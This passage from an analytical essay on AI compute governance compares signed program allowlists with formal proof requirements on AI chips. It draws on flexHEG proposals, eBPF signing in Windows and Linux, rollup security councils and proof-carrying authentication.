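Google says its registration rule is meant to protect users and stop criminals from hiding behind anonymity. When it announced the rule in 2025, it said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the wider internet than in apps on Google Play. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, replied that the rule would end its project in its present form, because it cannot make volunteer programmers register with Google. Few users could avoid the rule by buying a different phone, since more than 95% of Android devices outside China are certified, according to an F-Droid count cited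 by The Hacker News.

Registration identifies an app's developer but does not test what the app does. It should make repeat offenders easier to block, but it would not have kept out the signed Exploder control, whose author gave his name. It also creates a list of names that a government could demand. The developer of an app like HKmap.live would have good reason to fear that, even if Google never refused to register anyone.

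### What a proof requirement takes out of the authority's hands

With a proof requirement, the chip evaluates Check(Spec, c, p), whose only inputs are the specification, the program and the proof, so the developer's name, nationality and politics don't affect the result. Anyone can read the specification before starting work and learn what a program must satisfy. HKmap.live's developers had no such certainty, since Apple rejected, approved and removed the same app within about two weeks.

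To stop a program that meets the specification, a government has to get the specification changed, and the new version will apply to every program on every chip, including the government's own. It could add a clause banning one program by its hash, but everyone would see the clause, and the developer could evade it with a trivial change to the code.

A drawback of proof checkers is that they cannot make exceptions, as a human authority can. A hospital whose program breaks a rule for a good reason has to wait for the specification to change.

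Parts of the rule may also be hidden. Yang suggested that when a requirement is too complicated to write into the specification, the program might have to query a separate "black box" chip that outputs yes or no. The specification would require only that the program query the chip and follow its output. He wanted the chip to have no network connection, so that it could not send out information about the user. But users could not see how the chip reached its answers, and its designers would regain some of the discretion that the proof requirement was meant to remove.

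### Public rules that are unfair

A rule can be public, precise and the same for everyone, and still forbid things that people have a right to do. Yang mentions a specification that makes programs add hidden identifying marks to their output, which could help police trace forged banknotes. The same rule applied to all printed or written output would end anonymous publishing. A limit on the size of training runs, aimed at dangerous systems, could also stop a university's weather model.

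A company could also get the specification written to suit its own code, which was Yang's main worry. The slow loop described earlier, which fills a buffer one cell at a time, needs 4,003 instructions when n = 1,000. The fast loop, which fills four cells at a time, makes 250 passes of seven instructions each, so by the same count it needs 250 × 7 + 3 = 1,753. If a company that uses the fast loop persuades the people who write the rule to set a limit of 2,000 instructions, perhaps to save electricity, a competitor's slow loop will no longer be allowed. Both loops stay inside the buffer, and the limit has nothing to do with safety.

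Yang was optimistic partly because he expected complicated specifications to lose out, since they contain more errors and make proofs harder. He also pointed out that if a company left a gap in the rule for its own program, open-source programmers could use the gap too. These arguments apply to a long list of special conditions or a secret back door, but not to the limit of 2,000 instructions, which is simple and has no gap. The competitor's best hope is to write its own fast loop, which the rule allows, though a patent could prevent it.

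Even a well-drafted rule favours rich companies if others cannot afford the proofs, though AI systems are bringing that cost down. Companies can also influence the people who write the rules. *Provably safe systems* assumes that society will agree on its standards for AI, which it compares with those for medicines. It also concedes that corporations have become better at regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, and that no technical work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures its national government.

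With a proof requirement, people would therefore argue about the text of the specification instead of individual programs. That is an improvement if they can see the text, understand it and contest it before it takes effect. But few people can read a formal specification, so a small company might not learn that a rule excludes its program until its first proof fails.

### Rules for changing the rules

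Tegmark and Omohundro propose the provable meta-contract to address the problem of who may alter a specification. A meta-contract limits how anyone may create or change the provable contracts that control devices. It resembles a constitution that sets out how a parliament passes laws and which laws it may not pass, except that the hardware enforces it.

Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of meta-contracts vary greatly in how hard they are to formalize. A meta-contract could define a voting procedure, which is easy to express formally because a chip can count valid signatures. It could also require every contract to obey local laws. Those laws are written in ordinary language and courts disagree about what they mean, so somebody would have to interpret them and write a formal version before a checker could use them. At the highest level, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a meta-contract that encodes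 basic human values, but nobody can write that definition, just as nobody can define "does no harm". They accept that designing the terms of such contracts will take enormous work.

A meta-contract also needs protection from change, because if a vote can amend it, whoever controls enough votes can remove its limits. But its mistakes are permanent if nothing can amend it.

### How a flexHEG would update its rules

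In the flexHEG proposals, the guarantee processor's firmware contains the current rules, and the processor blocks any computation that would break one. The public keys stored in the processor determine who can change the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows for a range of key holders, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states.

Davidad, who devised the concept, wants the owner to be able to rely on the hardware never to leak or alter their data, even after later updates. The authority should also be able to rely on it to block forbidden computations, whatever the owner tries. The hardware may block a computation only under a disclosed rule, so that nobody has a secret way to shut down a particular customer. Davidad does allow rules to include some confidential data, such as test questions for evaluating a model, which owners would have to take on trust.

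The owner also shouldn't have to connect the chip to the internet. New rules can come in through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The authority could then broadcast updates without learning where the chip is or what it is doing.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a procedure for approving a firmware update. The processor checks the signatures on the update, ignores any from unknown keys and counts each authorised signer once. It accepts the update when the count reaches the required number. Small changes, such as adjusting a limit within a set range, could need fewer signatures than a change to the whole system.

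An update can also change who signs the next one. Suppose country A designs the chips and at first holds the only key. It signs an update that adds countries B and C as signers and requires any two of the three signatures for later updates. A can no longer change the rules alone, even if a later government regrets the decision. This is what Davidad means by a quorum that can change the quorum, and it would let one country's scheme become an international one without new hardware. But B and C could sign an update that removes A. To prevent this, the first update could require all three signatures for any change to the list of signers.

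The ten-minute updates that Davidad wants for emergencies would weaken the case for public rules. If a quorum can ban a program and then ban an altered copy ten minutes later, it has nearly as much discretion as an authority that signs programs. A developer might also need hours to prove that a program meets the new rule. Fast changes could be limited to emergencies and expire after a few days unless the quorum confirmed them with proper notice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Davidad co-wrote, gives three months as an example of how often chips might have to install an update.

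### Permanent limits on future rules

Davidad's permanent limits on later updates would let owners believe a promise about how the authority will use its power. With a proof checker, one way to set such limits is to give the chip two fixed rules. A baseline B describes programs that the chip must always admit, and an outer limit U describes the most that it may ever admit. If A(R) is the set of programs that satisfy a rule R, the chip accepts a new rule R′ only with a proof that:

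A(B) ⊆ A(R′) ⊆ A(U)

Let B allow programs that write only to cells 0 to 9, and let U allow those that write only to cells 0 to 99. Then:

- A new rule for cells 0 to 49 is acceptable, because it lies between the two.
- A new rule for cells 20 to 99 fails, because a program that writes to cell 5 satisfies B but not the new rule.
- A new rule for cells 0 to 149 fails, because it would admit a program that writes to cell 120, which U excludes.

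The outer limit, like the earlier rule that could only become stricter, protects against a thief who has the update key, while the baseline protects owners from the authority. If the quorum extends the baseline to cells 0 to 19 and the chip never lets it shrink, the quorum gives up the power to forbid programs that use only those cells.

Restricting future updates is harder than the case of memory ranges makes it look. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that early versions most likely couldn't do it. Designers would need a formal language for the rules, exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home", and a bottom layer of firmware that was right from the start, since nobody could correct it later. The paper adds that whoever has the power to set the rules might choose not to limit that power.

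A baseline is also hard to choose. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a generous baseline leaves little to govern, while a very restrictive one is almost worthless to owners. If somebody finds a security flaw in the baseline, the authority can fix the flaw only on chips whose owners cooperate.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a simpler limit, a ratchet that allows rules to become only more permissive. Making updates voluntary achieves this without formal definitions, because owners will install only the updates that give them more freedom. The ratchet would prevent anyone from imposing an abusive rule later, but also from responding to a newly discovered danger. It has to start from a very strict rule, which Aarne and Petrie think states might accept after a major AI accident.

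### What a signed allowlist could borrow

Most of these protections don't depend on proofs. An authority that signs programs could adopt several of them:

| Protection | Could a signed allowlist have it? |
|---|---|
| Several parties must approve a decision | Yes, but every program then needs several signatures |
| The quorum can change its own membership | Yes |
| New approvals can reach an offline chip through a one-way link | Yes |
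| Some programs stay approved for ever | Yes |
| Small groups of chips may run anything | Yes, if the chips can confirm how they are connected |
| The authority states a reason for each refusal | Yes, but the chip cannot check that it is the real reason |
| Anyone who meets the public rule gets in | No |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes permanent approvals, which authorities could use to mark a workload as irrevocably allowed. A company running an approved model would know that no later government could switch it off. But people may discover that a model is dangerous only after its release, and by then the authority would have given up the power to stop it.

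The same proposal would exempt clusters that are too small to do much damage and have too little bandwidth to join a larger one. This exemption may be the most useful protection for an allowlist to include, because students, small firms and political groups could run what they liked, and the authority would judge only the few customers with thousands of chips. The authority would have to lower the permitted size if better algorithms let small clusters train dangerous models.

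The number of signatures required affects censorship as well as theft. Aarne and Petrie suggest a licence valid with a signature from any one of several major states, so that no one's chips would stop working unless all of those states agreed. An allowlist could follow the same rule. If five bodies can each approve programs, a developer refused by one can apply to the other four. But thieves then need to steal only one key, and the most lenient body in effect sets the standard.

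An authority could also publish its criteria and a log of its approvals. This would make unfair refusals easier to challenge, because a company that met the criteria could show a court a similar program in the log. But the company's program still could not run on the chips until the authority signed it.

### Rival states under each arrangement

If two rival states, A and B, both depend on the restricted chips but only A signs programs, A can stop B's AI industry by refusing to approve new programs or to renew old ones. A's reviewers would also read B's code. B might tolerate this for a while if it had no other chips, but it would have a strong reason to build its own.

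A joint signer is an imperfect solution. If A and B each hold a key and one signature is enough, each can approve its own programs, so neither restrains the other. If both signatures are required, each state can block any program the other wants to run, and each will want to see the other's code before signing. Adding neutral states would allow other thresholds, but A and B could then be outvoted.

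If the states agree on a specification, they negotiate over its text instead of over each program. Neither has to show the other its code, and once the rule is in force, neither can stop a program that satisfies it. The drawback is that a state can't block a program it fears until both agree on a new rule, and the other state may find a gap in the specification first. The specification would also have to cover what the states fear. Aarne and Petrie doubt that rules checked entirely on the chip could do this any time soon, because the harm often depends on what people do with a program's output.

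Both states would have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. A back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. They guess this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The blocs would still need a way to trust the part that compares the outputs, perhaps by putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

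Aarne and Petrie's basic plan requires all the major states or blocs to sign any change to the rules. Under majority voting, the others could combine against one of them, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only it used. If a change needed seven of ten votes, a state would need four votes of its own to be sure of blocking it.

Requiring unanimity creates a different danger when rules expire. If the current rules lapse after three months and one state won't sign new ones, every chip stops. A state that had secretly freed its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. The plan therefore lets a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. If a single signature were enough to extend them, a state could agree to a stricter rule in public and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. One remedy would be to keep each state's key in a device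 that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting updates.

Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model to ask when a state would break an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning an AI race is worth U, and losing it is worth nothing. If the agreement collapses, a catastrophe that ruins both sides has probability d. If there is no catastrophe, the side that broke the agreement wins with probability w. Breaking it doesn't pay as long as:

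U × (1 − d) × w < 1

With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the left side is 1.35w, so the agreement holds if w is below about 0.74. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to about 0.56. These values are guesses. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, so it understates how attractive breaking the agreement would be to a real government.

The probability w depends partly on how fast the other side can respond. If B finds a way round the check on its own chips, A's chips remain bound by the old rules, and B can refuse to sign any change that would release them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement under which states verify each other's conduct without blocking any computation would probably be more stable. A could then abandon the limits as soon as it caught B. An allowlist that needed both states' signatures would leave A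 bound in the same way as a shared specification.

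## Combining signatures with proofs

A chip can check both a signature and a proof, and the protection depends on how its designer combines the two checks. Windows and Linux already combine signatures with automatic safety checks for small programs, although neither requires a formal proof from the programmer.

### Requiring both or accepting either

Suppose users submit 1,000 programs, of which 100 are harmful. The authority's reviewers wrongly approve 5% of the harmful programs and wrongly refuse 5% of the harmless ones. The proof requirement admits 20% of the harmful programs, because the specification doesn't exclude them, and refuses 20% of the harmless ones, because nobody can find a proof. If these errors are independent, the results are:

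| The chip requires | Harmful programs admitted (of 100) | Harmless programs refused (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| A signature | 5 | 45 |
| A proof | 20 | 180 |
| Both | 1 | 216 |
| Either | 24 | 9 |

Requiring both gives the fewest wrong admissions and the most wrong refusals, and accepting either does the reverse.

The errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. If all 100 harmful programs are harmful in purpose but obey the rules on memory, each can have a valid proof. A chip that requires both a signature and a proof then admits five of them, the same as with signatures alone, and still refuses 216 harmless programs. A chip that accepts either admits all 100. Reviewers may also become less careful if they expect the proof to catch what they miss.

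A chip that requires both a signature and a proof should verify the signature first. The proof checker then receives only files that the authority has approved, so an attacker cannot simply keep submitting false proofs, like those in Lean, until the checker accepts one. However, the authority can again refuse any program for any reason.

If chips ran any program that had either a signature or a proof, the authority could sign an exception for a hospital whose program breaks a rule for a good reason. But a thief with the signing key could sign any program, and the chips would run it.

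### Checking the proof outside the chip

An outside service could check each proof and sign the hash of every program that passes. The chip would only have to verify the signature, so its own checker would stay small. The service could run several proof checkers and repair a faulty one within hours. But the chip would again depend on a signing key, which someone could steal, and the service might sign a program without checking its proof.

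Outsiders could detect such a false approval more easily than a reviewer's mistake, because the same checker gives the same answer every time it runs on the same proof. If the service published each program with its proof, anyone could repeat the check. But they would discover the false approval only after the service had signed the program, and perhaps after a chip had run it.

Alternatively, the authority could sign the specification, and users could supply proofs that their programs satisfy it, as a flexHEG with a proof checker would allow. The authority would then decide what the specification requires instead of which individual programs to approve.

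| Arrangement | A wrong admission requires | A wrong refusal requires | A thief with the signing key can run | The chip contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | A mistaken approval | A refusal or delay by the authority | Any program | A signature checker |
| Proof only, with a fixed specification | A gap in the specification or a checker bug | A missing proof | Nothing extra, as no approval key exists | A proof checker |
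| Both | Both of these failures | Either of these failures | Any program that has a proof | Both checkers |
| Either | Either of these failures | Both of these failures | Any program | Both checkers |
| Proof checked elsewhere, result signed | A gap, a checker bug or a false report by the service | A missing proof, or a refusal by the service | Any program | A signature checker |
| Signed specification, proofs from users | A gap in the current specification or a checker bug | A missing proof under the current specification | Any program, after loosening the specification | A proof checker, and a signature checker for the rules |

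The table leaves out theft of the firmware key, which would defeat every arrangement whose checker is in firmware.

### eBPF for Windows

In 2021, Microsoft began adapting Linux's eBPF system for Windows. At first, a verifier on the user's machine checked each program, and a compiler there could then turn it into machine code. Even then, the design relied on a signature, since the verifier ran in a protected process that the Windows kernel trusted because it was signed (Microsoft, 2021).

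Running newly compiled code in the Windows kernel conflicts with a security feature called hypervisor-protected code integrity (HVCI). When HVCI is on, a protected part of Windows verifies the signature on each page of kernel code before that page may run. Newly compiled code has no signature, so Windows will not run it.

Microsoft's *Towards debuggability and secure deployments of eBPF programs on Windows* (2022) describes a solution that moves the check to the developer's side:

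1. A compiler turns the source code into eBPF bytecode, a simple set of instructions that the verifier can analyse.
2. The verifier confirms that the bytecode stays inside its sandbox and finishes within a set number of instructions. If it cannot, the build fails.
3. A tool called bpf2c translates each bytecode instruction into an equivalent statement in the programming language C.
4. Microsoft's ordinary tools compile the C code into a Windows driver.
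5. The developer gets the driver signed through the usual process for drivers.
6. Windows verifies the signature and loads the driver.

In this arrangement, somebody checks the program elsewhere and the machine checks only a signature. It has a weakness between steps 2 and 6, because the verifier examines the bytecode but the processor runs the compiled driver. A bug in bpf2c or the C compiler could introduce an unsafe write after the verifier's check. A service for AI chips could avoid this by requiring proofs about the final machine code.

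The signature at step 5 also doesn't show that anyone ran the verifier, because other Windows drivers carry the same kind of signature. A developer could skip the verifier and submit a handwritten driver, and Microsoft might sign it, as it did the malicious drivers described earlier. Microsoft suggested that a service could receive the bytecode, verify it, build the driver and sign the result. If the service used a key reserved for this purpose, its signature would show that the program had passed verification.

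Microsoft acknowledged that signing slows deployment, but said some customers accepted the delay to use eBPF with HVCI. The earlier check also lets developers learn that a program fails while they are building it, rather than when they try to load it on another machine. Scorpio Software's *Introduction to eBPF for Windows* reports that Microsoft is phasing out the mode that compiles programs on the user's machine, which would leave the signed driver as the main option.

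### Signed eBPF programs in Linux

Linux still runs its verifier on the user's machine and has added signatures beside it. According to Alden (2025), in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*, the first patches, by the developer KP Singh, went into Linux 6.18. (BPF is the older name for eBPF, and Linux developers use the two interchangeably.)

According to *BPF signing* in the Linux kernel documentation, a signed program must still pass every other check. Unsigned programs load as before unless the administrator sets a policy against them, in which case Linux requires both a signature and the verifier's approval. According to Singh's *BPF Signing*, the purpose of signing is to confirm who built a program and let administrators set rules on that basis. The verifier can't serve this purpose, because a program may stay within its memory and still record data that its user has no right to see.

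Linux adapts an eBPF program to each machine before running it, for example by filling in the positions of data fields that differ between versions of the operating system. So the adapted bytes no longer match the bytes the developer signed. Singh solved this by signing a small loader program that is identical on every machine. The loader adapts the real program and submits the adapted version for the verifier to check.

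An AI chip could divide the work in the same way. The authority would sign the code a company submits, and the chip would require a proof about the instructions the company's compiler produces from that code.

The developers disagreed about when the signature check is complete. In Linux 6.18, the signature covered only the loader, which contained a hash of its payload (the real program and its data) and checked the payload against it. Blaise Boscaccy, a Microsoft developer, wanted the core of Linux to check the payload instead. Linux's security modules, which enforce the administrator's policies, made their decision before the loader ran, so a module could record a success even if the payload then failed the loader's check. Singh replied that verifying a trusted loader amounts to verifying everything it loads. Alexei Starovoitov, who helps maintain eBPF, compared the loader to a self-extracting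 archive, whose signature covers the whole archive even though the unpacked files aren't signed individually.

Boscaccy then wrote Hornet, a separate security module, so that users could require Linux itself to verify a signature on all code running in its core (Boscaccy, 2026). Paul Moore, who maintains the security module system, argued in *Signed BPF + IPE Policies* (2026) that Linux should not have to rely on the loader for any part of the check. Singh objected that two signing schemes would harm everyone who distributes signed programs. Moore answered that programs signed for Hornet also passed the existing check.

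Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what goes into it, refused to accept Hornet. In a June 2026 email, he admitted he was not competent to judge between the two methods and had to rely on the eBPF maintainers, who had rejected Hornet. He also saw no point in a security module checking whether a signature had passed verification, since a program that fails doesn't load anyway. Moore replied that Hornet existed only because the eBPF developers had refused to accept any use cases except their own.

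Hornet's supporters lost that argument but got much of what they wanted. Borkmann (2026), another eBPF maintainer, proposed a patch in July to make Linux verify the payload when it loads the loader, and acknowledged that the earlier split was at the core of the long-standing objection. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a single signature now covers the loader and its payload, and Linux verifies it before any security module makes a decision. The documentation also notes that none of the policy modules supplied with Linux yet enforces such signatures, so administrators who want the rule have to write it themselves.

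Programs that software generates on demand remain difficult to sign. Høiland-Jørgensen (2025), in *Signed BPF programs*, asked how a loader with a fixed hash could handle them. Singh thought administrators would have to trust the software that generates them, which is the same compromise as signing a compiler for GPU kernels.

Shirudo, a new system, relies heavily on both checks. Cisco and OpenAI announced it in late 2026, according to Bisi's *Shirudo* (2026). It uses small eBPF programs to protect Linux machines from newly discovered flaws until the machines' owners can install a full repair. In *shirudo*, Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki propose that AI agents write these programs and that an operator sign them. They want protection within hours, and cite a 2026 flaw that one company took 26 to 30 hours to block on all its machines. The verifier can establish that an agent's program stays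 within its memory, but somebody still has to decide whether it blocks the right thing. Shirudo is also meant to withstand a hostile administrator, which brings it closer to an AI chip that has to enforce rules against its owner.

Someone who stole a signing key could load any program that the Linux verifier accepts, but no others, as in the table's row for requiring both. However, the verifier itself has had serious bugs.

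### Rollups and their security councils

Some blockchains already let proofs decide what happens to billions of dollars, and most of them keep a group of signers in reserve. A zero-knowledge rollup processes transactions outside a main blockchain, usually Ethereum, to make them cheaper. A program on Ethereum, called a contract, holds the users' deposits and stores a hash of the rollup's current state, including everyone's balance. To replace the hash h with h′, the rollup's operator must prove this statement:

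There is a list of valid transactions that turns the state with hash h into the state with hash h′.

The contract checks the proof without rerunning the transactions. If the proof system is sound, the operator cannot invent a payment, even if it has every key the company owns.

The exception is a key that can change the contract. Many rollups have a security council, often about a dozen people, that can replace the contract or its proof checker in an emergency. If nine of twelve signatures are enough to do this without delay, the contract in effect accepts either a valid proof or nine signatures. Thieves with nine keys could install a checker that accepts everything and take the deposits.

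L2BEAT, an independent website that monitors rollups, grades them by how far they still depend on such people. At Stage 1, a council of at least eight members can override the proof system if three-quarters of them agree. At Stage 2, the council can intervene immediately only when the contract itself detects a fault, such as two proof systems contradicting each other. Users must have at least 30 days to withdraw their money before any other change takes effect.

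In late 2025, four of the best-known general-purpose zero-knowledge rollups (ZKsync Era, Starknet, Linea and Scroll) still had councils that could replace the proof checker, and none of the four had reached Stage 2. The few rollups that had reached it were small. Some of these ratings may have changed since.

The main reason for keeping a council is that proof systems have bugs. In September 2023, the security firm ChainLight reported a flaw in ZKsync Era that would have let a dishonest operator prove a false result. Only ZKsync's own operator could submit proofs at the time, and the contract waited about a day before paying out, so an outsider could not simply have used the flaw to take money. ZKsync's developers fixed the flaw, and no one is known to have exploited it before then. A signature requirement on a chip would similarly limit the harm from a faulty proof system. Somebody also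 has to approve changes to a rollup when Ethereum changes or the rollup's developers add features.

An AI chip could adopt the Stage 2 rule by running two proof checkers and letting a council decide only when the checkers disagree. This would wrongly refuse fewer programs than rejecting every disputed one. The 30-day notice suits chips less well, because a rollup's users can withdraw their money before a change they dislike takes effect, but a company in the middle of a training run may have no other chips to move to.

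### Signatures as premises in a proof

In *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (1999), Andrew Appel and Edward Felten combined signatures and proofs in one logic for access control, such as deciding who may read a web page. The requester supplies a proof that the owner's policy allows the request, and the server checks the proof. Signed statements can appear in the proof as premises.

The logic includes formulas such as "K says F", which means that the holder of key K has asserted the statement F. A valid signature on F establishes that K says F, but not that F is true. Whether F follows depends on which of K's statements the policy accepts as true.

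Suppose an AI chip accepts rules from an authority A. The authority delegates the judgement of a program's purpose to a reviewer R. A company submits a program with hash h, two signed statements and a proof about the program's code. The chip checks the following argument:

1. A says: "Any program may run if it satisfies Spec and R says its purpose is acceptable." A's signature establishes this.
2. The chip accepts rules from A, so the quoted rule applies.
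3. R says the purpose of the program with hash h is acceptable. R's signature establishes this.
4. The program with hash h satisfies Spec. The company's proof about the code establishes this.
5. Therefore, the program with hash h may run.

A single proof checker checks the whole argument, using a signature verifier for steps 1 and 3. R judges what no specification can express, and the proof covers what R would probably miss. Someone who stole R's key could approve a program's purpose but would still need a proof that the program satisfies Spec, whereas someone who stole A's key could issue a new rule and run anything.

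The authority can enforce most of the arrangements in the table with the same checker by changing the rule. The rule "A approves the program" gives a signed allowlist, and the rule "the program satisfies Spec" gives a proof requirement. Joining these rules with "and" or "or" gives the two combinations.

Appel and Felten's logic is so general that no procedure can find every valid proof automatically, which is why they left the search to the person making the request. Lujo Bauer and colleagues later used this idea at Carnegie Mellon University to build Grey, a working system in which mobile phones assembled proofs to open office doors. These proofs showed who had given permission to whom, and were much shorter than a proof about a training program would be. A chip that used the logic for proofs about both permissions and code would also need the instruction model that proofs about code require.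 Its designers would also have to handle expiry and revocation, because a correct proof can rest on a permission that the authority has since withdrawn.

### Designing the first chips for a later change

Russell did not describe the hardware that would make the change from signatures to proofs possible, but earlier examples suggest what chips sold in the first stage would need:

- **A check on the final code.** The chip must be able to stop each piece of machine code before it runs, including kernels that a compiler produces during a job. A chip that checks one signature when the job starts may have no suitable place to check later proofs.
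- **Room for the checker and proofs.** Nobody knows how long a proof for a complete training program would be, so the security processor should be able to read a long proof in parts.
- **A rule that the authority can replace.** The first chips need firmware that accepts a new condition. This rules out fixing the whole check in read-only memory, and adds an update key that thieves could steal.
- **A documented instruction set.** The manufacturer must describe the machine instructions precisely enough for someone to write a formal model of them.
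- **A way to retire the signing key.** The chip could burn a fuse after which it no longer accepts a program on the strength of a signature alone.

Many approved programs will have no proof when the second stage begins, so the chips will probably accept either a signature or a proof for a while. During that time, the protection is only as strong as the weaker condition, and anyone who steals the old signing key can still run any program. This risk lasts until the authority retires the key, but retiring it too early would stop legitimate programs that still lack proofs.

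The authority could instead require a proof as well as a signature, starting with a modest property such as memory safety. This would not increase the number of programs wrongly admitted, but companies would need both a review and a proof, and the authority could still veto programs until it dropped the signature requirement.

An intermediate stage could reduce the risk. An outside service would check proofs and sign the programs that pass, as Microsoft suggested for eBPF, while the chips continued to check only signatures. Researchers could then measure how often companies fail to prove legitimate programs, and find bugs in the checker while it was still easy to repair. Once the results were good enough, the manufacturer could move the checker onto the chip. Companies could keep their existing proofs if the specification and proof format stayed the same.

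### Who might prefer to stay with signatures

Russell wanted software companies to release some products only for type-B machines, which would encourage people to buy chips that refuse programs by default. But a chip with a signed allowlist is already a type-B machine, so these products would not help move such chips from signatures to proofs.

The approving authority has the clearest reason to stop at the first stage, since a proof requirement would take away its power over individual programs and any fees it charged for approving them. Established AI companies might also prefer signatures if they already had approval and their smaller competitors were still waiting. Manufacturers might not want to publish their instruction sets. A government that can quietly ask the authority to refuse a program would also lose that option under a proof requirement.

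Yang hoped in 2012 that industries interested in restricting software would pay for the research needed for proofs. But an authority with a working signature scheme has little reason to do so, because signatures already give it more control than proofs would.

People could also oppose the change for good reasons. The specification might still have gaps, the checker might have had a recent bug, or the rule might exclude every useful language model. An authority that wanted to keep its power could give the same reasons, and outsiders would find it hard to tell its real motive. Published results from the intermediate stage would help by showing how many programs the proof check had wrongly refused and how many known harmful ones it had let through.

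The operating systems show little sign that a shift from signatures to proofs would happen by itself. Linux began with an automatic check and later added signatures. Windows moved its check off the user's machine, which now relies on a signature instead. Rollups are moving towards proofs, but their largest operators have kept their security councils for years.

A legislature could set a deadline for the second stage, and manufacturers could build the date into the chips. The authority could not then delay the change by doing nothing. But if nobody had written a usable specification by the deadline, the chips would have to either refuse all new work or run programs without an adequate check. It would be safer for the deadline to require the authority to publish its evidence and to let a legislature or court decide whether signatures should continue.
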